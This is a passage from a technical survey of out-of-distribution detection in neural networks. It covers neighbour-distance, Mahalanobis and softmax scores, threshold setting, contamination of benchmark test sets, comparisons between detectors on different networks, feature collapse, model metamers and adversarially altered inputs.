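Stoica and colleagues keep the fDBD score but replace the distance to each boundary with the distance to a counterfactual, a point that the network assigns to the other class. One version uses the input's nearest unlike neighbour in each other class. Another, called NICE, starts from such a neighbour and copies its features into the input a few at a time, looking for a closer point that still changes the prediction.

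They ran the rival methods with OpenOOD's code, so those FPR95 figures probably follow its reversed convention. AUROC is safer to compare. The table gives the mean over four OOD datasets, using the better of the two versions where both were tested.

| Training data | Neighbour distance | fDBD | Counterfactual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.971 |
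| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.891 | 0.902 | 0.926 |

Stoica and colleagues suggest that the gain on CIFAR-100 is large because measuring distances to more classes makes the score more accurate. However, AUROC fell by only 0.002 when they used the 25 most probable classes rather than all. A network with 200 classes also gained much less than the one with 100. The CIFAR-100 test included no near-OOD images. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set for ImageNet, counterfactual distance and fDBD scored almost the same, at 0.806 and 0.805.

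Very distant inputs are also a problem. Far beyond all the training data, an input is about as far from any example as it is from the centre, so its score approaches 1. For CIFAR-10, ordinary images averaged 0.32 with the nearest-example version of the score, and house numbers averaged 0.19. If those averages come from the full formula, a score near 1 would make a very distant input look more ordinary than the ordinary images.

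### Combining agreement and distance

Raina and Schmah put distance and class labels into one formula. They search among the logits, and measure the distance d to the k-th neighbour overall and the distance d_c to the k-th neighbour within each class c:

score = d + d_nearest − (average of d_c over the other classes)

where d_nearest is the smallest of the class distances. A high score is a warning. The first term is large for inputs far from everything. The remaining terms compare the nearest class with the rest, so they are close to zero for an ambiguous input and strongly negative for one that clearly belongs to a single class.

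With the two tight clusters from the previous section, A at (0,0) and B at (4,0), an ordinary A input at (0.5,0) scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. The ambiguous input at the midpoint scores 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and the distant one at (−20,0) scores 20 + 20 − 24 = 16, so both unusual inputs score well above the ordinary one. The label terms cannot offset a very large d, because an input's distances to the two clusters differ by at most the distance between the clusters, which is 4 here, while d can grow without limit.

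The experiments used small training sets. FPR95 here follows the reversed convention. For an ordinary network fine-tuned on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the extra terms lowered FPR95 from 42.3% to 31.7% and raised AUROC from 0.818 to 0.903. But the largest logit alone did about as well, with an FPR95 of 33.3% and an AUROC of 0.907. With 1,000 handwritten digits, AUROC rose only from 0.854 to 0.870, and FPR95 got slightly worse.

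The gain on digits was much larger when Raina and Schmah averaged the logits of 500 networks drawn from a Bayesian model, which represents uncertainty about the weights. FPR95 fell from 41.3% to 20.2%. Averaging probably gives more reliable distances when there are few training examples, but it requires running all 500 networks on every input.

Keeping the two scores separate, rather than adding them, lets the user see why an input got a high score. Each score also detects cases that the other misses.

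| Input | Neighbours' labels | Distance | Agreement score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear handwritten 4 | All 4 | Small | Accepts | Accepts |
| Digit between a 4 and a 9 | Split | Small | Flags | Accepts |
| Strange image on the far side of one class | All the same | Large | Accepts | Flags |
| Strange image between several classes | Split | Large | Flags | Flags |
| Strange image that the network places inside a class | All the same | Small | Accepts | Accepts |

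To use both scores, we can rank each against the same calibration set and flag an input if either rank is extreme. If each score alone flags 5% of ordinary inputs, the two together flag between 5% and 10%. Setting each to 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%, but we then miss some inputs that a single score would have caught at 5%.

Averaging the two ranks can miss an input that has only one of the two kinds of problem. An input that is farther from its neighbours than 99% of the calibration examples are from theirs, but has typical agreement, might have ranks of 0.01 and 0.40. Their average of 0.205 looks unremarkable, but the smaller rank is enough for a warning.

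### Neighbours of a text

All the tests of distance scores above used images, so their error rates may not hold for language. The method is easy to apply to a text classifier because the classifier has a fixed list of labels, a training set small enough to search and usually one representation for the whole text.

This method is harder to apply to a language model that generates text. The pretraining data are usually too large to search and often secret, so the stored examples must come from elsewhere, such as the fine-tuning data or a sample of ordinary prompts. A large distance then means that a prompt is unlike those examples, even if the pretraining data contained thousands of similar texts. For example, a model deployed to answer cooking questions may answer a tax question well, but the detector should still flag it if the stored prompts are all about food.

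The score also depends on how the input is represented. The last token's features reflect what the model is about to write, while an average over all tokens reflects more of the prompt's content. A short harmful instruction inside a long ordinary document may barely change the average. Typical distances can also vary with prompt length, so a threshold set on short questions may flag long documents just because they are long.

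In the attribution experiments of Jiao and colleagues, harmless refusals that resembled the unsafe conversations in style and topic caused errors in the search among hidden representations. The experiments tested retrieval, not OOD detection, but a distance score would probably have the same weakness. It should detect a prompt about a new subject or in a new format more easily than a new kind of request in familiar wording, so a fair test would need to include both.

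## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

To use a distance score as a warning, someone must choose a cut-off. They can do this using only ordinary inputs, but they need OOD test data to measure how many unfamiliar inputs the cut-off catches. The common test sets have faults that can change which detector looks best.

### A threshold from ordinary data

To set the threshold, we measure the distance from each of 1,000 held-out inputs, drawn from the same source as the training data, to its k-th nearest training example. The 950th smallest distance is the threshold that accepts 95% of these inputs. The share of new ordinary inputs it accepts will differ slightly from 95%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With only 100 held-out inputs, the standard deviation is 2.2 points.

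As with neighbour counts, training examples can't replace the held-out inputs. With k = 1, each training example would be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so the threshold would be zero and the detector would flag every new input that was not an exact copy of a stored one. Leaving each example out of its own search removes the zeros, but the network still tends to place the examples it has fitted closer to the rest of their class than it places new inputs. If 95% of training examples have their k-th neighbour within 0.30 but only 85% of new ordinary inputs do, a threshold of 0.30 would flag 15% of ordinary inputs instead of 5%.

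Held-out distances also come out too small when near copies, such as neighbouring frames of one video, end up on both sides of the split. All the frames of a video, or all the scans of a patient, should go on the same side.

A single threshold can also flag some classes far more often than others. Suppose 90% of ordinary inputs belong to compact classes and 10% belong to one varied class, such as tools. The threshold might flag 2% of inputs from the compact classes and 32% of the tools, which is still 5% overall. A separate threshold for each predicted class would reduce the share of tools flagged to about 5%. These thresholds must depend on the predicted class because the true class is unknown when an input arrives. However, the varied class gets a looser threshold, so unfamiliar inputs that the network labels as tools are more likely to be missed.

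Per-class thresholds are worth using when false-alarm rates differ between classes by more than chance. With 50 held-out examples, a class with a true rate of 5% will have six or more flagged about 4% of the time, so a few such classes out of a hundred could be due to chance. By the conformal argument from the section on neighbour agreement, a class needs at least 19 held-out examples before even its largest distance can serve as a 5% threshold, so classes with fewer have to share a threshold.

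### Why most warnings can be wrong

The rarer OOD inputs are, the larger the share of warnings that are false, and neither FPR95 nor AUROC reflects this. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, and FPR95 is 29.15%, the mean that Sun and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. The detector flags 5% of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, which is 495, and 70.85% of the 100 OOD inputs, which is about 71. About one in eight of the 566 flags is correct.

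| | 1% OOD | 10% OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs flagged | 495 | 450 |
| OOD inputs flagged | 71 | 709 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12.5% | 61% |
| OOD inputs accepted | 29 | 291 |

In general, if a share π of inputs is OOD, the detector flags a share α of ordinary inputs and it accepts a share F of OOD inputs, then

share of flags that are right = π(1 − F) / (π(1 − F) + α(1 − π))

A better score helps less than one might expect when OOD inputs are rare. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector that caught all 100 would still raise 495 false alarms at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, so only about one flag in six would be right. For half the flags to be right, the detector would have to catch the same 71 OOD inputs while flagging only about 0.7% of ordinary inputs. A looser threshold would reduce false alarms to that rate but let more OOD inputs through. FPR95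 doesn't show how many more, so anyone who plans to accept 99% of ordinary inputs should measure the detector at 99%.

A detector that is right in one flag out of eight may be fine if a person glances at each flagged photograph, but useless if each flag stops a production line.

### Test sets that are too easy

The 29.15% is an average over five collections of far-OOD images, and a different collection can give a very different figure. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large image network, and reported the lowest FPR95 that any of them reached on each test set. It was 1.2% on photographs of plants, 16.9% on the curated set NINCO and 65.0% on the paper's own new set. The best detector for each set was picked after seeing the results, so someone who had to choose one in advance would do worse.

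Their set contains 655 images from ImageNet's own validation data. Each had an ImageNet label, but reviewers later could not assign it to any of the 1,000 classes, and human annotators then agreed on a specific class outside the list. One example is a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Because people had already mistaken these images for members of a class, the selection favours hard cases. The 65% figure therefore applies to lookalikes and should not be used as an estimate for whatever a camera happens to see.

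Chance does not explain the gap. For a test set of n OOD images, the standard error of FPR95 is at most 1/(2√n). With 655 images, that bound is 1.95 points, so the 95% margin of error is under 3.9 points.

Averages also hide differences between classes within a test set. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, with every image checked by hand for ImageNet objects. The paper's best detector, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which the network classified as bagels.

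Detectors can also fail on inputs that look nothing like the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, including the all-black, all-white and all-grey frames that a broken or covered camera might produce. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey frame, while softmax confidence accepted none. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a set as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images. Averaging the results over all the sets would hide a failure like this.

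### Ordinary objects in OOD test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO because many older test sets contain classes that a detector should accept. They inspected 400 random images from each of the sets commonly used with ImageNet. Leaving out unclear cases, they found ImageNet objects in the following shares of the images.

| OOD test set | Images containing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
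| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the class lists. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". The rest is incidental, such as a zebra among the pictures of striped textures.

When an OOD test set contains images that are really in-distribution, a detector's correct decision to accept them is counted as an error. If 59.5% of the test set is in-distribution and a detector accepts those images at the usual rate of 95%, its measured FPR95 is at least 56.5%, even if it rejects every true OOD image. These images also shrink the measured differences between detectors. On the same test set, two detectors with true rates of 20% and 40% would have measured FPR95s of 64.6% and 72.7%.

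Contamination can also favour the weaker network. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges in the background and was marked wrong, while a ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence and was marked right. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four sets, FPR95 improved for both softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, and more for Mahalanobis distance on every set.

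This weakens some of the ImageNet results in the previous section, where places and textures were two of the four test sets. The plant images are nearly clean, so the comparison on them is more reliable.

Cleaning is hard work, and one reviewer's judgement is not enough. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 2,597 images, of which earlier annotators had marked 474 as belonging to no ImageNet class and the rest as uncertain. They found that 197 of the 474 did contain an ImageNet object.

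### Choosing k without looking at the answers

If we try ten values of k on the test images and report the best result, we overstate the detector's performance. Part of the advantage is luck, but the larger danger is that the chosen k suits only one kind of OOD input. A value tuned on textures may do badly on unfamiliar animals, and we wouldn't find out by testing on the same textures.

Some researchers avoid this by tuning on artificial outliers. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) set a parameter of their detector by adding random noise to held-out ordinary images and treating the results as OOD. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) used at most 100 ordinary images, whose features they blended and mixed with noise. Both approaches keep the test data unseen. But noisy images are an unusual kind of unfamiliar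 input, so the chosen setting may still be poor for near-OOD data. A practical alternative is to tune on one collection of real OOD images and test on others of a different kind.

### Changed light and style

Suppose we set the threshold of a street camera's detector using daytime photographs, whose neighbour distances average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the distances are roughly normal, the 95% threshold is 0.40. At dusk the average rises to 0.38, and the detector flags about 37% of the photographs, although they show the same cars and pedestrians. If the classifier still labels them correctly, the flags are useful for detecting the change in conditions, but nearly all of them are useless for predicting errors.

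The standard benchmarks mostly leave this question out, because their in-distribution images come from the same source as the training data. Zhang and colleagues added full-spectrum detection to OpenOOD v1.5, a setting that considers detection together with the classifier's ability to cope with such changes. The detector for the radar networks in the previous section flagged many images that the networks classified very accurately, which shows why the two belong together. A test with changed images should therefore report the flagged share separately for images the classifier gets right and images it gets wrong.

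### How the detectors rank

Comparisons between detectors give little support to the assumption that a detector which does well on a benchmark will do as well in use. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on selecting detectors on a budget, describes this assumption as recurring in the field. In the earlier OpenOOD v1.5, which has results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, the best detector changed from one benchmark to another.

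Detection performance depends as much on the network as on the score. Hassan and colleagues tested softmax confidence, energy and neighbour distance on the same networks in *DAVIS*. The table shows FPR95 (%) on far-OOD images, averaged over six test sets for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet.

| Network | Trained on | Softmax | Energy | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 58.43 | 35.61 | 30.43 |
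| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 66.16 | 39.75 | 49.09 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 65.45 | 59.14 | 64.18 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 78.13 | 50.31 | 67.21 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet | 61.26 | 78.48 | 69.14 |

Each of the three scores comes first on at least one network. On Swin-B, a transformer, the ranking also depends on the metric. Softmax confidence has the lowest FPR95, but neighbour distance has the highest AUROC, at 0.870 compared with 0.818 for softmax and 0.625 for energy.

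Changing the features helped more than changing the score. These networks compute each last-layer feature by averaging a map of activations over all positions in the image, which discards how much the activations vary. Hassan and colleagues added a multiple of each map's standard deviation to its average, then searched for neighbours as usual. FPR95 fell from 69.14% to 37.17% on Swin-B and from 67.21% to 39.43% on ConvNeXt-B. Poor results from neighbour distance may therefore be due to the features.

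On near-OOD images with ResNet-50, neighbour distance had a lower mean FPR95 (80.90%) than softmax confidence (87.11%) or energy (87.33%), but this lead came entirely from one of the three test sets, ImageNet-O. On the other two, SSB-hard and NINCO, neighbour distance did worse than both rivals. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so softmax confidence was bound to fail on them and accepted 100%.

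Hassan and colleagues left out Mahalanobis distance because of the computation it requires. This omission matters because Bitterwolf and colleagues had already found in 2023 that, on a vision transformer with extra pretraining, Mahalanobis distance clearly outperformed softmax confidence, while neighbour distance did much worse than softmax. In the newest comparison, by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a Mahalanobis score had the lowest FPR95 on six of eight supervised networks. All six scores used features scaled to length 1, a step that neighbour distance also depends on. Plain neighbour distance did not rank first on any of the eight networks.

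The margins were small, though, with the runner-up 2.1 points behind on ResNet-50 and 2.8 points behind on DINOv3, a large self-supervised network. The evidence for the Mahalanobis family's overall lead is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact order on any one network. Even the best combination accepted 64.4% of the OOD images.

Classifiers for narrower subjects show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports results for five datasets, including satellite images, food and rubbish. Mahalanobis distance scored higher than neighbour distance on all five. Neighbour distance scored higher than softmax confidence on all five, and higher than energy on three.

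The most systematic attempt to explain these reversals is *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025). They compared 22 scores on VGG-13, an older convolutional network that they trained from scratch in three ways, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The training sets were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in the representations of CLIP, an image–text model. Because small differences in rank can arise by chance, they used a statistical test to find groups of scores that did not differ significantly from the best one.

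Energy and the largest logit were most often in the top group for near-OOD images on VGG-13. For far-OOD images, the best scores were based on the geometry of the features, including fDBD and NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with the logits. NNGuide was the only neighbour-based score in the study, so the result does not directly apply to plain neighbour distance. On the vision transformer, the best scores were mostly those that measure how poorly a few main directions of the training data reconstruct an input's features. Softmax confidence was still among the best scores for the separate task of finding the network's mistakes on ordinary images.

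Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect the pattern to neural collapse, which was far advanced in VGG-13 and weak in the transformer. They used eight measurements of collapse on the training data to predict a shortlist of good detectors, without any OOD data. When they fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. On ImageNet networks and vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, so detectors for most current networks still need to be tested.

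The ranking of detectors can change with how a network was trained, even when the architecture stays the same. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training recipe. None of the 21 detectors was best for all the networks.

Improvements on far-OOD images may also fail to carry over to near-OOD ones. In *Catalyst* (2026), Hassan, Ngo and colleagues multiplied the energy score by a factor computed from the activation maps. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this lowered mean FPR95 on far-OOD images from 35.50% to 16.59%. The method improved only marginally on the best existing detector when tested on near-OOD images from CIFAR-100.

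For a large pretrained image network, Mahalanobis distance on scaled features is now the stronger first choice. Neighbour distance is still worth running alongside it, because it makes no assumption about the shape of the classes and provides examples a person can inspect. Softmax confidence and energy take almost no computation, so the comparison should include them too.

### What a test report should state

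Two detectors described as using "nearest neighbours" may be quite different, so a reader can repeat or judge a test only if the report gives the following details.

- The reference data: which training examples the detector stores, how many there are, and whether they are all of the training set or a sample.
- The network, how it was trained, and the layer that supplies the features.
- The similarity measure, including whether the features are scaled to length 1, and whether the search is exact or approximate.
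- The value of k and the data used to choose it.
- The threshold rule: the share of ordinary inputs it should accept, the number of held-out inputs behind it, and whether it differs between classes.
- Every kind of OOD input in the test, near and far, with the number of images and how anyone checked them for ordinary objects.

The report should give results for each kind of input as well as the average. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every OOD class, so that readers can look up the inputs they expect to meet. Each result needs a margin of error, since with 100 images, FPR95 can be uncertain by almost 10 points either way. The report should also state which FPR95 convention it uses, include softmax confidence on the same images as a baseline, and list the false-alarm rate for each ordinary class. With an estimate of how common OOD inputs will be in use, it can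 also include how many warnings will be right, which is the number that matters most to whoever has to answer them.

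## Unfamiliar inputs that look ordinary to the model

Suppose a neural network learns to classify inputs made of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its training data has 100 examples of class A, all with x₁ = 1, and 100 of class B, all with x₁ = 3. In both classes x₂ varies between 0 and 1, so it does not help to tell them apart. The network learns to use x₁ alone and represents each input by its value of x₁.

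The input (1, 500) then has the representation 1, like every A in the training set. For any k up to 100, its k nearest neighbours are all As at distance zero. An ordinary new A gets the same result, so any threshold accepts both or rejects both. Mahalanobis distance, softmax confidence and energy cannot separate them either, because each depends only on the representation.

Keeping x₂ in the representation does not reduce the training loss, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the weight on x₂ towards zero. In practice a small weight may remain. If it is 0.001, x₂ = 500 would shift the representation by 0.5, which is easy to detect. But x₂ = 5, also far outside the training range, would shift it by only 0.005, which ordinary variation in x₁ would probably hide in real data.

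A search among the raw inputs would show that (1, 500) is unfamiliar, since the nearest training example is at least 499 away, but raw distance is little help with photographs.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a general version of this example. They consider training data that all come from one domain, such as X-rays. The features that mark an image as an X-ray are the same for every class, so they are no use for telling diseases apart. The theorem concerns a representation z that keeps everything needed to predict the class y and as little else as possible, which means minimising

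I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

I is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity contains about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. If the domain features are independent of the class features, the best z contains no information about the domain.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real training does not compress this thoroughly. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on several single-domain datasets and got an FPR95 of 38.9% for images from other domains. It would have been 95% if the network had made those images indistinguishable from ordinary ones. Still, networks trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% for handwritten digits, which people can easily tell apart from medical scans. Standard benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can miss this problem because they contain many kinds of object, so classifiers trained on them need a wider range of features.

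### Unusual features and unfamiliar inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature-based and logit-based detectors are fundamentally mismatched to the task of establishing whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based detectors, including neighbour distance, measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Logit-based detectors measure whether the model is unsure which of its labels to pick. Training a classifier only on its own classes does not require it to learn to distinguish inputs that come from a different distribution.

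Their simplest demonstration uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by features such as fur, which dogs also have. When the network was given dogs, which it hadn't been trained on, their features almost entirely overlapped the cats' in a two-dimensional plot. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network would presumably have learned to separate dogs from cats if the task had required it.

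Li and colleagues call this first kind of failure indistinguishable features. To measure it on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier for each of four networks on the features of both ordinary and OOD images, then tested it on held-out images of both kinds. This "oracle" had information that no real detector has, but it still made mistakes on difficult OOD sets. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error, which no feature-based detector could avoid.

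A linear oracle's error is a reasonable estimate of how much the features of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs overlap, but it is not a proven limit on how well other scores can do. Suppose the ordinary inputs form a cluster and the unfamiliar ones lie in a ring around it. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear oracle would do little better than chance, but neighbour distance would separate them perfectly. The error is irreducible for every score only where the two kinds of input have the same features, as in the example with x₁ and x₂.

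The second failure comes from irrelevant features. Here the representation contains the difference, but the distance also includes many directions unrelated to it. Suppose a representation has 100 coordinates that vary independently among ordinary inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs are the same except that one coordinate is 4 higher. If we score inputs by distance from the average on that coordinate alone, the AUROC is 0.995. With all 100 coordinates it falls to about 0.77, because chance variation in the other 99 hides most of the shift. But a detector that kept only the first coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.5 on unfamiliar inputs that differ in some other coordinate instead.

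Li and colleagues found a similar result in real networks. They ran principal component analysis on the ordinary and OOD features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

Picking the best of four settings on the test data inflates the gain somewhat, but a more serious problem is that a setting that suits one kind of unfamiliar input may not suit another. With one vision transformer, keeping the 32 directions that worked well for ImageNet-OOD, a curated set of new object classes, made detection worse on textures and plants. Someone who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect therefore can't know which directions to keep. Two existing methods that try to discount irrelevant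 directions using only ordinary data improved detection little or not at all on the transformers.

### What carries over to neighbour distance

These feature tests used Mahalanobis distance, so their figures are not error rates for a neighbour search. When the representations are identical, the first failure applies fully to a neighbour search too. When they only overlap, as with the dogs and cats, a neighbour search would probably also do badly, though its AUROC might not be 0.537.

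The second failure also affects Euclidean distance, but less severely. Euclidean distance includes the irrelevant coordinates too, but unlike Mahalanobis distance, it doesn't give extra weight to directions where the training data vary little. On a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance to the nearest class average. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they did so, so some of the error on that network came from Mahalanobis distance's weighting.

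In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) trained 20 document classifiers, each with one of four document types left out, and tested whether a detector could recognise the missing type. Averaged over the four types, neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.98 for a linear classifier trained on examples of both familiar and missing types. The comparison is inexact because the linear classifier used measurements of how the representation changed when parts of the network were switched off, whereas the neighbour search used the representation itself.

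In a second test, on newsgroup posts, the missing class was a group about Mac hardware. Every detector without OOD training data scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the linear classifier reached 0.882. Much of the information needed to identify the missing class was therefore available, but the detectors failed to use it.

A low score can also occur because the "unfamiliar" class was in the training data. Balachandran's first test treated memos as unfamiliar although the network had trained on them, and neighbour distance scored only 0.634. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, neighbour distance scored 0.924. Before concluding that a network has discarded information, it is worth checking that the class was absent from both the training data and the stored examples.

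### Different images, the same numbers

A network is invariant to a change in its input if the output of some layer stays the same. Some invariance is necessary, since a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls invariance excessive when the network ignores changes that alter what a person would say the input is.

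Researchers built an invertible network, whose input can be calculated exactly from its final list of numbers. The network uses some of those numbers as its logits, one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and does not use the rest to classify. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first. The network was a competitive classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18. The researchers could also make a ResNet-152, which is not invertible, give nearly the same logits for unrelated images.

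The images matched at the logits, so the experiment most weakens the case for detectors that search among logits. In the invertible network, the ignored numbers still differed between the images, and a search that included them could have found the difference. The result does not show that two unrelated images have the same neighbours in a hidden layer.

The researchers also ran a simpler test with points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. The network learned to tell the spheres apart with 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one ignored, did not fail in this way.

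Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It rewards a network for having enough information to predict the label, but not for using every feature related to the label. They propose an extra term that penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the label from the ignored numbers. This should push all the class-related information into the logits. It would not help with x₂ in the first example, because x₂ is unrelated to the labels.

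In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied model metamers, which are artificial inputs whose representation at a chosen layer nearly matches that of a natural image or sound. They made metamers for several layers of ten image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People recognised most metamers from early layers, but their accuracy for the last layers was close to chance, which is about 6%. Many metamers from the last layers looked like noise, but the networks classified them as reliably as the originals.

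In a neighbour search at the matched layer, such an image is almost the same point as the natural one, so it gets nearly the same neighbours at nearly the same distances. Two speech-recognition networks and four self-supervised networks, which learn from images without class labels, gave similar results. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not help.

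Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on slightly altered inputs, made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still much harder to recognise than natural images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that networks trained to withstand small changes were more likely to miss small changes that altered the true class. These findings can both be true because training a network to ignore every small change will also make it ignore the few that matter, even if its broader measure of similarity becomes more like a person's.

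Feather and colleagues also found that metamers people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. Much of what a network is insensitive to is therefore specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Metamers from the late layers of a single network were again unrecognisable, but those matched to several networks at once could look natural. This is a reason to compare an input's neighbours in two different networks, since an input that one network represents like an ordinary image may stand out in the other.

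Metamers prove that such inputs exist, but they don't show how often they occur. A camera is very unlikely to produce one by accident. In ordinary use, the dogs that resemble cats are more worrying because they need no special construction.

### Deliberately altered inputs

People can also alter an input to make a classifier get it wrong, often with changes that are hard to see. Papernot and McDaniel designed DkNN, which counts disagreeing neighbours across the layers, partly to detect such inputs. Papernot and Frosst report that softmax confidence on altered traffic signs was mostly above 0.9, while credibility peaked at around 0.2. For a small share of the signs, the neighbours still voted for the correct label.

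Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, tested DkNN on handwritten digits altered to mislead it, and its accuracy fell from 98.83% to zero. Papernot and Frosst replied that accuracy alone is the wrong test, because DkNN also produces a credibility score for each prediction and users can reject predictions with low scores. Mean credibility in that test was 0.05 for the altered digits, compared with 0.66 for unaltered ones. Papernot and Frosst added that many of the altered digits had become ambiguous to people too, such as 6s that had faded into 5s, and that ambiguous digits should receive low credibility.

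The reply is fair for that test, because although all the labels were wrong, most had low credibility, which served as a warning. Other results in the same paper weaken the reply. When Sitawarin and Wagner allowed larger changes, accuracy was 0.6% and mean credibility rose to 0.38. In two further tests, with different limits on the changes, 28% and 43% of the altered digits passed a credibility cut-off of 0.1. These inputs were not designed to get high credibility, so someone who aimed for that could probably raise it further.

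The same cut-off reduced accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%. Sitawarin and Wagner consider this a serious drawback, though a cut-off of 0.1 rejects about a tenth of ordinary inputs by design. They still consider credibility a more robust warning than softmax confidence. This evidence supports using credibility to catch some altered inputs, but not relying on it when someone has a motive to evade it.

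### Larger and self-supervised encoders

If a classifier discards too much information, one remedy is to search for neighbours in the representations of a network trained on more varied data. Li and colleagues agree that such representations generally help. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of softmax confidence fell from 83.2% with a ResNet-18 to 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million images without class labels.

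They object that the improvement is slow and incomplete. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%, and the best of six real detectors did clearly worse than the oracle. Some apparent gains also arose because the networks had already been trained on the "unfamiliar" classes. Detection improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come.

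Higher accuracy is not a dependable sign of a better encoder for this purpose either. Among the 54 networks that Li and colleagues compared, detection by softmax confidence mostly improved with ImageNet accuracy, but the relation was looser above about 75% accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the study of 56 ResNet-50 networks from the previous section, also finds that accuracy does not reliably predict detection performance.

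Self-supervised or general-purpose features can also fail in the opposite way from a classifier's features. Yang and colleagues searched for neighbours in the features of a pretrained network without fine-tuning it. Their FPR95 was 0.9% for images from other domains but 79.7% for new classes within the same domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports a similar pattern for Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained network, with 1.09% for other domains and 81.21% for new classes. A general encoder easily distinguishes a digit from an X-ray, but it may represent two lung diseases almost identically.

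*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) concludes from proofs and experiments that detectors trained without labels are unsafe to rely on, because the features they learn may not include the ones that define the classes. Many benchmarks don't reveal this problem because their out-of-distribution images look quite different from the training data, so the paper introduces a test in which the two kinds of images overlap heavily.

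Contrastive training with labels does not solve the problem in narrow domains either. It greatly improved detection by neighbour distance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but in *Beyond the Class Subspace* it reduced the FPR95 for new classes within a domain only from 70.28% to 64.68%.

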